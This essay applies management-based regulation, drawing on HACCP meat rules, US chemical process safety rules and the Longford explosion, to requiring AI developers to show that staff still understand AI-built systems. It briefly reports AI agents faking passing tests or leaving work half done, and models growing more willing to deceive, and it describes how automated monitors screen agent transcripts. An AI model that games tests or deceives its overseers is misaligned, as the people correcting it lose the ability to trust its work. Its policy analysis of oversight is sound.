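# Management-Based Regulation and Human Understanding of AI-Built Systems

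## What is management-based regulation, and why apply it to human understanding of AI?

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study the hazards of its own work, plan against them and, in most versions, follow the plan and keep records. The regulator lists what the plan must contain and leaves the methods to the firm. Governments have used it for meat and fish processing, chemical plants, mines and railways. Researchers have recently proposed rules of this kind for companies that develop artificial intelligence. One proposal would require those companies to show that their staff still understand systems that AI tools have largely built.

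Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named the approach and compared it with two older ones. They say that any organisation plans, acts and produces outputs, which include side effects on other people (polluted water, injured workers, contaminated food) as well as goods for sale. Firms tend to produce too many of the harmful side effects, so the state intervenes, which it can do at any of the three stages. Technology-based regulation applies to the acting stage and prescribes the equipment or steps a firm must use. Performance-based regulation applies to outputs and sets a result to reach or avoid, but leaves the means to the firm. Management-based regulation applies to planning.

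At a plant that makes cooked beef patties, the main worry might be that Salmonella survives the cooking. A technology-based rule might prescribe a type of oven and a fixed cooking time, and the inspector would check both. A performance-based rule might cap the share of finished patties that test positive for Salmonella. The plant could cook them however it liked, and the inspector would send samples to a laboratory. A management-based rule would require the plant to work out for itself where Salmonella could get in or survive, decide what to do about it, and write down a plan. The inspector would then read the plan and check whether the staff follow it.

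Management-based regulation is attractive because the people who run a plant know its production line far better than any official does. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers may find their own rules more reasonable than the government's, and so obey them more readily, and that firms with room to experiment may find cheaper or better methods. They also admit that "good management" is ambiguous. An inspector can easily see whether an oven is the right model, but has to use judgment to decide whether a firm has thought hard enough about its hazards. This is one reason regulators do not use this kind of rule everywhere.

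### How HACCP works

The US meat rule illustrates management-based regulation in detail. For most of the twentieth century, federal inspectors judged carcasses by sight and smell, a practice known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at finding bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. The duties below come from the current text of *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), in the Code of Federal Regulations. The patty plant and its numbers are invented.

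The plant starts with a hazard analysis. It draws a flow chart of every step from the delivery of raw beef to the finished product and lists the hazards "reasonably likely to occur", meaning those a prudent plant would control because they have happened before or reasonably might. The rule covers bacteria, drug residues, pesticides, natural toxins and physical hazards such as metal from a worn grinder blade.

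Next the plant picks its critical control points, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. The oven is the obvious one for Salmonella, and a detector at the end of the line might be the one for metal.

Each control point needs a critical limit, a maximum or minimum value that separates safe from unsafe operation. Our plant might choose a core temperature of at least 71°C. Its critical limits must at least be designed to meet any performance standard that the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the department's inspection agency, has set for the product. The best-known management-based rule therefore includes a performance-based rule.

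The next step is monitoring. The plan states how staff will check each limit and how often, such as by probing one patty every half hour. The employee must write down the actual temperature, rather than tick a box, at the time of the reading, and add the date and their initials.

Suppose the probe reads 66°C. The plan must already specify a corrective action and who is responsible for it. Staff have to find and remove the cause, bring the oven back under control, take steps to prevent a repeat and keep any unsafe patties off the market. If something happens that the plan does not cover, the plant sets the product aside, reviews whether it is fit to sell and has a trained person decide whether to add a new hazard to the plan.

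Verification checks both whether the plan works and whether people follow it. When the plan is new, the plant repeatedly tests the plan's limits and procedures to see that they control the hazard. After that, it calibrates the thermometers, watches employees take readings and reviews the records. It must reassess the whole plan at least once a year and whenever a change could affect the hazards. The rule's examples include a new supplier, a new processing method, higher production volume and new personnel.

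Before a batch leaves the plant, someone there has to review its records and confirm that the batch met every critical limit or that staff dealt properly with any failure. Where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the records.

The plant does most of the checking itself, and the government checks afterwards. A company official signs the plan, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that the firm doesn't need FSIS's approval before it starts work. FSIS's *HACCP Regulatory Process* (2021) describes two kinds of task for government inspectors. In a Hazard Analysis Verification, they review the hazard analysis, the plan and the supporting documents. Their other HACCP checks depend on the type of production, so a plant that slaughters, cuts and grinds has separate checks for each. The federal rule also lets inspectors take a temperature at the oven themselves or send product to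 a laboratory.

FSIS can find a HACCP system inadequate on five grounds. Four concern process: a defective plan, staff who skip the tasks in it, missing corrective action and missing records. The fifth is that the plant made or shipped adulterated food, so a system can be inadequate even if its paperwork is perfect. The law may also treat a plant's products as adulterated solely because the plant has no proper plan or ignores it.

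The rule has little to do with what people understand. Whoever writes or reassesses the plan must have completed a course in HACCP principles, but need not work at the plant. US chemical safety law has a similar structure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted its process safety management standard (PSM) in 1992, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The standard requires firms that handle highly hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and audit their own compliance every three years.

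### What AI now does at the companies that build it

The people who approve AI development work are doing less and less of it themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. Its leaders estimate that the share is 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

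The amount of code has also grown, with a typical Anthropic engineer merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But it is quite a good measure of how much code there is to read.

In September the company followed up with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the work AI does across its AI research and development (R&D), not just in coding. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. In August Claude was at AL4, where AI "leads", for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator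 on more than 90% of the work, and Claude was fully autonomous on none of it. The Reuters story that The Business Times ran as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March, a small difference that doesn't change the trend.

These are Anthropic's figures about itself, and it built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

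A partial outside check came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders must largely take the reasoning on trust. The exact 26% figure deserves less weight than the direction of the trend, which looks solid.

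### How the people in charge can lose track

None of this proves that Anthropic's staff understand their systems less than they did, but there are several reasons to expect it. The most obvious is the volume of code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Based on a retrospective analysis, the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but when Claude finds a bug in code it wrote, no engineer has to understand the bug.

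The role left to people is also less demanding. Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition of the "leads" level in which the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", and they observe that it does not require understanding. A person can do all three by checking whether the result seems right.

Monitoring does not fill the gap, because software does most of the monitoring too. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and a slower system checks the transcripts afterwards. According to Mint, the slower system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one to two per 1,000. If both reports describe the same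 flags, people see about one in every one to two million transcripts this way. This may be a sensible way to catch a rogue agent, but people cannot learn from it what the agents built.

People may also get out of practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those without it. Some staff at AI companies describe the effect in themselves. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

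Those are anecdotes, and some of the numbers suggest the opposite. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from a later set of Anthropic figures, that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. So people are still involved, and the agents are limited by how much attention people give them. But the figure doesn't show how closely people check the agents' work. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and takes this as a sign that Claude makes fewer mistakes, but the rate would also fall if people had stopped checking. Bodkin and colleagues consider interventions the closest thing to a measure of understanding that the companies publish, yet find that even these can't distinguish someone who understands the code from someone who reacts only to its output.

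### Three things a person might understand

"Understanding the system" can mean at least three things. Suppose a team wants a model to get better at programming, so it has AI agents change the mix of data used to train the model.

Someone on the team might understand the code and the training process: what the change does, how the agents implemented it, and what else they changed. Someone might understand the experimental results, which means knowing what the agents compared and whether the gain is real or comes from a flawed test. And someone might understand how the trained model behaves across the situations it will encounter and, if possible, why.

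Understanding how a model was built is different from understanding how it behaves. An engineer can know every line of the training code without knowing that the new model has become more willing to deceive its users, which a tester who has never opened the code may discover in an afternoon. Bodkin and colleagues account for this difference in their proposed comprehension audits, in which staff explain a piece of research to independent auditors without AI help. Staff would need a deep understanding of design, implementation and process, and good familiarity with the findings. They would need to know only as much about the root causes of the model's behaviour as the industry in general knows, which is not much. Bodkin and colleagues quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), who describe a model's behaviour as "an emergent property" that nobody can yet infer from its code.

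The AI developer is in a worse position here than the patty plant. Food scientists know what heat does to Salmonella, so the oven temperature is a good indicator of whether the patty is safe. No comparable science connects how well an engineer understands the training code with how the resulting model behaves.

Still, the code matters because agents sometimes fake a passing test or leave a job half done, and people who do not look at the code will not notice. Bodkin and colleagues warn that once such a flaw is in a trained model, removing it means retraining, and that developers may never detect it. Companies also use new models internally before any public release, so a check done only at release comes late.

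In HACCP's terms, the companies have begun to monitor, and they publish some of the readings, but they have no critical limit. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value of its automation metrics at which it would have to hold back. A comprehension metric (any measure of how well the responsible people understand a system, its design or the work that produced it) could supply such a limit. If people who understand what they are building catch dangerous flaws before training begins, the metric would show early whether a developer is managing its risks. But if understanding the code reveals little about how the model will act, measuring that understanding would take up the time of people who could have been studying the model, and would falsely reassure the regulator.

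## When should regulators ask for planning rather than results?

If the government can measure a result cheaply, it usually makes sense to regulate that result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance-based rules then generally cost less than technology-based ones, because each firm can look for its own cheapest method. Regulators turn to planning mainly when they can neither check the result nor prescribe the equipment.

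### The two conditions

The argument starts from what regulation costs the government. If research, monitoring and enforcement were free, any of the three approaches would work. Officials could write an infinitely detailed technology-based rule and revise it after every invention, or they could tax each firm exactly the social cost of its pollution. But governments have limited money and usually know less than the firms do, so the best approach depends on what officials can find out cheaply.

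Regulators can't always assess output cheaply, though they don't always have to measure it directly. An official can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, and Coglianese and Lazer accept any proxy that correlates well with the real output. Meat safety is harder to assess. A laboratory can detect Salmonella, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and bacteria can be so unevenly spread within a batch that a representative result would take many samples. No laboratory test can show whether a chemical plant handles its chemicals safely, and serious accidents are already so rare that a plant with a clean record may just have been lucky.

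The other condition is that firms differ from each other, or that each of them keeps changing, so a single prescription will suit few of them for long. If firms have similar operations and stable technology, officials can study the industry once and prescribe what works. Fruit juice processors varied too much for this. The US Food and Drug Administration observed that "no two processors use the same source of incoming materials", technique or facilities. The US chemical safety standard covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical factories to wastewater plants, when Coglianese and Lazer wrote.

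They combine the two conditions in a figure with four quadrants. If outputs are cheap to measure, both performance-based and technology-based rules are workable when firms are alike, but the regulator should set results when firms differ. If outputs are costly to measure and firms are alike, it should prescribe technology. If outputs are costly to measure and firms differ, neither approach works well. Firms' advantage in knowledge is greatest in this last case, and so is the potential gain from making them use it.

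The article allows for exceptions to this rule of thumb. Good management might do more than the available technology even in a uniform industry. A regulator can also split a problem into parts and treat each differently. US meat rules, for example, set Salmonella standards and also require HACCP plans.

A more serious problem is that an official who knows too little to specify which oven a company must use may also know too little to recognise a bad hazard analysis, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge.

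### Does AI meet the conditions?

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argued that AI calls for management-based regulation. They compare this approach to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but needs someone to hold the other end. A guardrail is a fixed barrier that needs no attention once it is in place, and they think AI is too varied and changes too fast for guardrails to be the main form of regulation.

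Much of their case rests on how varied AI is. AI tools screen for cancer, steer cars and select what people see on social media. The models differ in structure and training data, and small changes in training can greatly change a model's performance. The harms vary as much as the uses, and a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists more than 1,000 AI risks.

A simple prescription, such as a ban on racial variables, can fail. The model may still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from finding out. Requiring results is no easier for regulators if nobody can define them. Voluntary standards often ask for algorithms that are "fair", "safe" or "explainable". Coglianese asked in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the argument published in The Regulatory Review, "Exactly how safe is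 safe enough?"

Most of this variety is across AI as a whole, but a rule on human understanding of AI-built systems would apply mainly to frontier developers, which build general-purpose models at or beyond the current limit of capability. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) counts only a handful of these companies and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies resemble each other much more than a drug factory resembles a wastewater plant. They all train large models, test them for dangerous capabilities and adjust them with human feedback. Officials could learn how each company works, so the argument from differences between firms is weak here.

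The argument from change over time is much stronger. A technology-based rule from early 2025 might reasonably have specified how programmers should check each other's code. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, so such a rule would have covered only a small part of the work. Safety techniques change too. For several years developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human ratings of their answers. Schuett and colleagues report that by 2024 research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A rule that prescribed the older technique would soon have been out of date.

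Regulators can test only some of what an AI system does. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted car brake should pass the same test as any other brake. General-purpose models have too many uses for one test of that kind, but a regulator can still test specific behaviour. It can ask a chatbot for instructions on self-harm and check whether the answer directs the user to a crisis line. It can also measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. But a failure that occurs once in many millions of uses may never appear in a practical number of trials. As with chemical accidents, no regulator would want to wait for the worst failures to happen in order to measure how often they occur.

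So frontier AI only partly meets the conditions. Planning rules make sense because the work changes fast and some failures are too rare to test for, but these reasons don't justify replacing tests that work. A chatbot's answers to questions about self-harm, for example, are better evidence than its developer's written plan for handling them. The small number of firms is also an advantage, though the theory doesn't emphasise it, because a government could read ten plans closely but could never do so with 25,000.

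### What AI developers would have to do

Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, a developer would document what its system is for and how people use it, and identify how it could fail or cause harm. The developer would then write procedures to reduce those risks, and its engineers and data scientists would have to follow them. The procedures might include red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. The law could also give regulators access to the plans and the training data, and let outside auditors review them.

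The duties would be stricter for more dangerous tools. Coglianese and Crum first ask whether a person doing the same task would need regulation, and then what the worst outcome could be. Customers may cancel their subscriptions if a film recommendation tool fails, but a pizza delivery robot that fails may hit someone. They would also impose stricter duties if a tool's training data or design had caused trouble before, for example by leaking sensitive information.

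One of Coglianese and Crum's cases shows that having a human overseer doesn't guarantee effective oversight. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't tell whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That seems plausible, but the company already had a human overseer, and she didn't prevent the crash. An overseer at an AI developer could pay full attention and still fail because AI agents built the system and she doesn't understand it. Coglianese and Crum expect any plan to include staff training, and they discuss research that tries to explain models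 to the people who build them, but they don't propose a way to check that the explanation has worked.

They also acknowledge that good results are "never guaranteed" and that, without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and produce plans that satisfy the regulator only on paper. Some form of audit is therefore necessary. Auditors can do little without information about how the developer trained the system and how it operates, and today's voluntary disclosures may not give them enough. The Regulatory Review essay adds that a firm may take its duties seriously at first and then let them decay into "rote paperwork exercises". It also says the evidence that such rules can reduce risk is clearer than the evidence on their long-term effects.

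Coglianese and Crum also concede that regulators can use a few guardrails alongside the leash. If a specific risk has an obvious remedy, such as the crisis line, a regulator can prescribe it. The EU's AI Act mixes the two approaches by requiring a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems and banning some uses outright, including social scoring by governments. Because Coglianese and Crum allow for this mixture, their disagreement with people who call for guardrails is smaller than the title suggests. It is mostly about which approach regulators should rely on more.

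### How much should the rules specify?

Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be. They define a rule as a requirement that prescribes or forbids particular behaviour, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to interpret it. For AI, a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol, while a principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure".

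They group management-based regulation with the principles, though they note that scholars disagree about whether the labels are interchangeable. The grouping is a little rough because management-based rules vary in how specific they are. HACCP lets the plant choose its methods but specifies exactly what records it must keep. Regulations under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act require little more of firms than a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. A regulator that decides to require planning therefore still has to decide how closely to prescribe it.

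The trade-off between specific rules and principles is familiar from other industries. Firms know what a specific rule requires, and inspectors can check compliance cheaply, but the rule goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. A principle lasts longer and rewards firms that find better methods, but it costs more to enforce and shifts some responsibility for public safety from lawmakers to the firms.

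Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as good practice becomes clear. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as which categories of information developers must report. Regulators would closely supervise how developers apply the principles. Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would also urgently need to build their own expertise.

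The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, which they list:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are the people best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
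- Frontier companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, they say, a regime with more rules might be better. It could list permitted training methods, forbid particular capabilities or cap the computing power used to train a model.

The assumption that regulators can judge company practices seems the weakest. Assessing a safety case is probably easier than writing a rulebook, but it still isn't easy. A 2002 government audit of US meat inspection, cited by Coglianese and Lazer, found that inspectors were present in every plant and could check whether staff followed the HACCP plan, but lacked the expertise to assess the plan's design. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all their plans could take up to five more years. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, but they would be harder to assess and would change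 more often.

Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about incentives doesn't clearly favour principles either. A company that puts profit or speed first may interpret a principle to suit itself, or it may follow a rule to the letter and exploit its gaps. US nuclear regulation also developed in the opposite direction from the one they propose. It began with concrete rules written by government experts and later became more principle-based.

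Events since 2024 have not properly tested the proposal. President Trump has rescinded the 2023 executive order that Schuett and colleagues counted among the first US steps towards regulating frontier AI. Outside scrutiny has grown in some places, but METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic falls far short of oversight by an on-site regulator with the power to correct what it sees.

### Will a firm plan if it might not like the answer?

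Even in an industry that meets both conditions, a firm may choose not to study its own hazards. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this choice with a two-stage model.

At the first stage, the firm decides whether to plan, at a cost C that it knows in advance. At the second stage, it decides whether to carry out its plan. Doing so brings the firm a net benefit M, which can be negative. The firm learns M only by planning, so at the first stage it has to rely on an expectation, E(M).

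The government can impose two penalties. P1 is the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 is the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan. Because these are expected values, a $1 million fine with a 10% chance of detection counts as $100,000.

The choices are easiest to follow backwards. At the second stage, the firm has already spent C on planning and cannot recover it. It carries out the plan if M is greater than −P2, that is, if acting costs it less than the penalty would. At the first stage, it plans if E(M) − C is greater than −P1. Without government involvement, both penalties are zero, so the firm plans if it expects to gain more than planning costs, and acts if the plan turns out to be profitable.

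Suppose that planning has a 10% chance of uncovering an improvement worth $1 million to the firm, and a 90% chance of finding nothing or something that would lose money. An unregulated firm can ignore the money-losing plans, so they count as zero:

E(M) = 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The firm will plan if planning costs less than $100,000.

What the government has to enforce depends on whether planning looks worthwhile beforehand and whether acting on the plan turns out to be worthwhile, which gives four scenarios.

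| Scenario | Before planning | After planning | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E(M) − C > 0 | M > 0 | Nothing |
| B | E(M) − C < 0 | M > 0 | Planning |
| C | E(M) − C > 0 | M < 0 | Implementation |
| D | E(M) − C < 0 | M < 0 | Planning and implementation |

In Scenario A, the firm's interests are close enough to the public's that a voluntary scheme is sufficient. The European Commission runs one for environmental management, on the theory that pollution is often a sign of waste. Many firms have joined, though some may have done so for the publicity.

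In Scenario B, the firm doesn't expect planning to be profitable, but once it has a plan, it finds that acting on it is. The government only has to get the firm to plan, either by punishing firms that don't or by paying for training and advice. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals works this way. Firms must study how they use the chemicals and have an authorised planner certify their plans, but they don't have to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The regulator's job is fairly easy here because it may only need to check that the firm made a serious effort to plan.

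Scenario C is the reverse. A firm studies its operations to save money and finds a change that would help the public but cost the firm more than it gains. If regulators require firms to make such changes, firms will expect this and take it into account when deciding whether to study their operations.

Coglianese and Lazer extend their example to show how. The firm still has a 10% chance of finding the $1 million improvement. It now also has a 10% chance of finding something that benefits only the public, on which the regulator will force it to spend $2 million:

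E(M) = (0.10 × $1,000,000) − (0.10 × $2,000,000) = −$100,000

The firm would now refuse to plan even if planning were free. The public loses both the costly improvement and the profitable one, which the firm would have found and might well have made without regulation.

A large enough penalty for not planning can reverse this. If planning costs $50,000 (a figure added here for illustration), the firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so P1 must be higher than that. If the regulator catches only one non-planner in ten, the fine itself must exceed $1.5 million. If the regulator lowers P2, the penalty for inaction, to $500,000, a firm that discovers the $2 million measure will pay the penalty instead, and E(M) rises to $50,000. Firms may then start planning again, but the public still doesn't get the costly measure.

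Coglianese and Lazer say Scenario D, in which the firm wants neither to plan nor to act, is probably the most common. They put food safety here because investigators struggle to trace contaminated food to one plant, so the plant bears only part of the cost of its mistakes. HACCP therefore requires firms both to plan and to follow their plans, and the regulator has to be able to judge both. If it cannot judge the planning, firms will design their plans to save money, and if it cannot check what happens afterwards, firms will not carry out even good plans.

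### A developer that must stop when nobody understands

Coglianese and Lazer's article doesn't discuss AI, so applying its model to human understanding is an inference. Suppose a regulator told developers to stop work on any component once they discover that nobody on their staff understands it. Planning would mean checking for such components, for instance by asking engineers to explain the software that selects the training data. C would be mostly the engineers' time. M would be positive if the check exposed a bug that the developer wanted to fix anyway. It would be negative if nobody could explain the component, because the developer would have to stop work to study or rebuild it while competitors carried on.

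The developer has a duty to halt only if it makes the discovery. If the probabilities and dollar amounts were the same as in the extended example, it would do better not to ask the question. A halt at a frontier company would probably cost far more than $2 million, so the incentive not to ask would be even stronger.

Without openly refusing, the developer could check only the simplest components, accept vague explanations or let an engineer read out an AI-written summary. Coglianese and Lazer see the same temptation in food plants, where a manager gains little by listing a hazard that the inspector would miss and that would be expensive to fix. A duty to halt would therefore have to come with a duty to check, and someone outside the company would have to see the questions and answers, whatever form of audit or penalty the law used. A milder consequence, such as a month to restore understanding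 before having to stop, would also help by giving the developer less to fear from an honest answer.

The model may overstate how calculating developers are. Coglianese and Lazer mention another theory, in which managers settle for what seems good enough and don't search for anything better. On that view, a duty to look can help just by directing their attention. The Anthropic employee who lost track of their own work was not hiding anything from a regulator. Developers who have been too busy to check, but would want to fix what they found, are in Scenario B. Requiring them to check and keep records could achieve a good deal, even without any power to halt work.

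That is less likely where restoring understanding would take months and most of the benefit would go to the public. Developers would then be in Scenario D, and if a rule required only the check, they would record what nobody understood and continue the work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set itself a limit on automation, which is at least consistent with Scenario D.

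## How do hazardous industries check that staff understand the plant?

Since 1992, the process safety management standard (PSM) has required US chemical plants to record how they checked that each operator understood their training. This requirement is closer to a comprehension metric than anything in the meat rules, but firms choose the check themselves and can choose even a very bad one.

### What a US chemical plant has to prove

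*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the current text of which is on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires a firm to write down what it knows about the chemicals, the process and the equipment before it analyses its hazards. The record must include the safe limits for temperature and pressure, the consequences of going outside them, and what would happen if someone mixed the wrong substances by accident. The stated purpose is to let the employer and the operators "identify and understand the hazards".

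If the original technical information no longer exists, the firm must reconstruct it, and may do so during the hazard analysis. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to work out how a component functions if the agents that built it left no usable explanation.

A team carries out the hazard analysis. The standard lists several acceptable methods, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or the temperature fell. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must have experience of the specific process, and one must know the analysis method. The firm has to resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and update the analysis at least every five years.

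PSM also covers changes to the plant. Before making any change other than replacing a part with one that meets the same specification, the firm must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. It must also train affected staff before the changed process starts up. These duties seem the most relevant in the standard to AI development, where the system changes every day. Somebody has to be able to state why the change should work, but the standard doesn't require the person who authorises the change to understand the explanation.

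Every operator must learn the outline of the process, its operating procedures and its hazards, with refresher training at least every three years. The firm must keep a training record with each operator's name, the date and "the means used to verify that the employee understood the training". The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't require an independent examiner, so a firm could enter either "written test" or "supervisor asked" as the means.

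This duty also leaves out some of the plant's staff. Contractors who do maintenance or specialist work must keep the same record for their own staff. The plant's own maintenance workers must be trained, but the standard doesn't require a record of whether they understood the training. Engineers and managers who design or approve changes don't have to take any test. They are the closest equivalent to the people at an AI company who approve what the agents produce, so copying PSM's training rule into AI law would miss the group that matters most.

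The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule on chemical accidents, which sorts processes into tiers. EPA's *Do the OSHA PSM training requirements satisfy RMP personnel training?* explains that the agency copied the PSM training text almost word for word for its Program 3 tier. For Program 2, it left out the documentation. The Program 2 rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training* (2013), asks for operators who are "trained or tested competent", so a firm that trains people need not test them. Operators in both tiers need a refresher at least every three years so that they understand and follow current procedures, according to EPA's *How often must employees complete refresher training?*

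HACCP requires less. Its only proof of competence is a course taken by the person who writes the plan, and nobody has to check whether that person understands the plant's own production line.

### The Longford explosion

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. Esso trained and assessed its operators, and its safety management system had most of the same parts as PSM. A Royal Commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) investigated the explosion, and the state coroner later drew on its report in the *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*.

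Gas Plant 1, the oldest of three at the site, had been running since 1969. It separated heavier hydrocarbons from raw gas by chilling the gas and passing it through towers called absorbers, where a light oil soaked them up. The oil was called "lean" before it absorbed the hydrocarbons and "rich" afterwards. The plant heated the rich oil to drive the hydrocarbons off, then sent the hot lean oil back to the absorbers through heat exchangers, where it warmed the cold rich oil flowing the other way. The circulating oil therefore also kept parts of the plant warm.

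Overnight, an unusual amount of cold liquid built up in one absorber and overflowed into the rich oil. This disrupted the equipment downstream and raised the level in a tank. A control valve closed in response, the flow dropped, and at around 8.20 am the pumps that circulated the lean oil shut down automatically.

After the pumps stopped, cold liquid kept flowing in with nothing to warm it. Within roughly an hour, a heat exchanger called GP905, which normally ran at about 100°C, had cooled to −48°C, cold enough to make its steel brittle. Ice formed on the outside, and a second exchanger, GP922, began to leak.

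The operators tried repeatedly to restart the pumps. They could have bypassed the low-flow shutdown, but neither of the two operators knew how. Staff shut down the plant at around 11 am and concentrated on the leak. They decided to warm GP922 by restarting the flow of warm oil, and at about 12.17 pm one of the pumps started. Hot oil entered GP905 and warmed part of it while the rest was still extremely cold. The stress cracked a weld at 12.25 pm and the vessel burst. A cloud of vapour drifted about 170 metres to some heaters with open flames and caught fire. The fire took more than two days to put out, and Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

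Nobody involved in those decisions understood that losing the lean oil was dangerous. If they had, they could have closed off the cold liquid leaving the absorbers. The people standing around the leak had more than 200 years of experience at Longford between them, by the Commission's count. An old manual had an instruction for operators to shut down the absorbers if the lean oil stopped, but it didn't explain the danger, and the plant no longer used it.

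The judge who later sentenced Esso said that only one man had known the danger, a maintenance fitter named Vandersteen, who saw the ice, got on his bike and left. He had learned about brittle metal in the Navy, not from Esso. In the coroner's account, however, a production coordinator named Shepard said he had realised that an impact could fracture a vessel that was too cold. Minutes before the rupture he was trying to reduce the oil flow through GP905, but the control room misheard his instruction. He then operated a switch, apparently unsure what it would do. His knowledge was correct and almost relevant, but hot oil was already flowing by then.

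### How Esso had checked its operators

The inquiry also heard how Esso assessed operators during training (Wright, Berman and Turner, 2003, *Competence Assessment and Major Accident Prevention*). If an operator gave a wrong answer, the trainer coached them and then asked whether they now understood. If the operator said yes, the trainer ticked the item off. Operators told the inquiry that saying no took courage.

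Even correct answers were weak evidence that operators understood the plant. Operators had learned from the training manual that a certain valve prevented "thermal damage", but they didn't know what thermal damage was.

The accounts differ on what the training covered. Wright and colleagues say operators had learned about the dangers of cold metal becoming brittle. The Commission found that no programme had covered the circumstances in which brittle fracture might occur, or the hazards of losing the lean oil. The Commission's finding deserves more weight because it heard the witnesses. Both accounts could be true, though, if the course mentioned brittle metal without connecting it to anything that could happen at Gas Plant 1.

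A stricter examiner might not have helped. If nobody at Esso had identified the loss of lean oil as a hazard, the exam would not have covered it, and an operator who understood everything in the course could still have restarted the pump.

### The study that never took place

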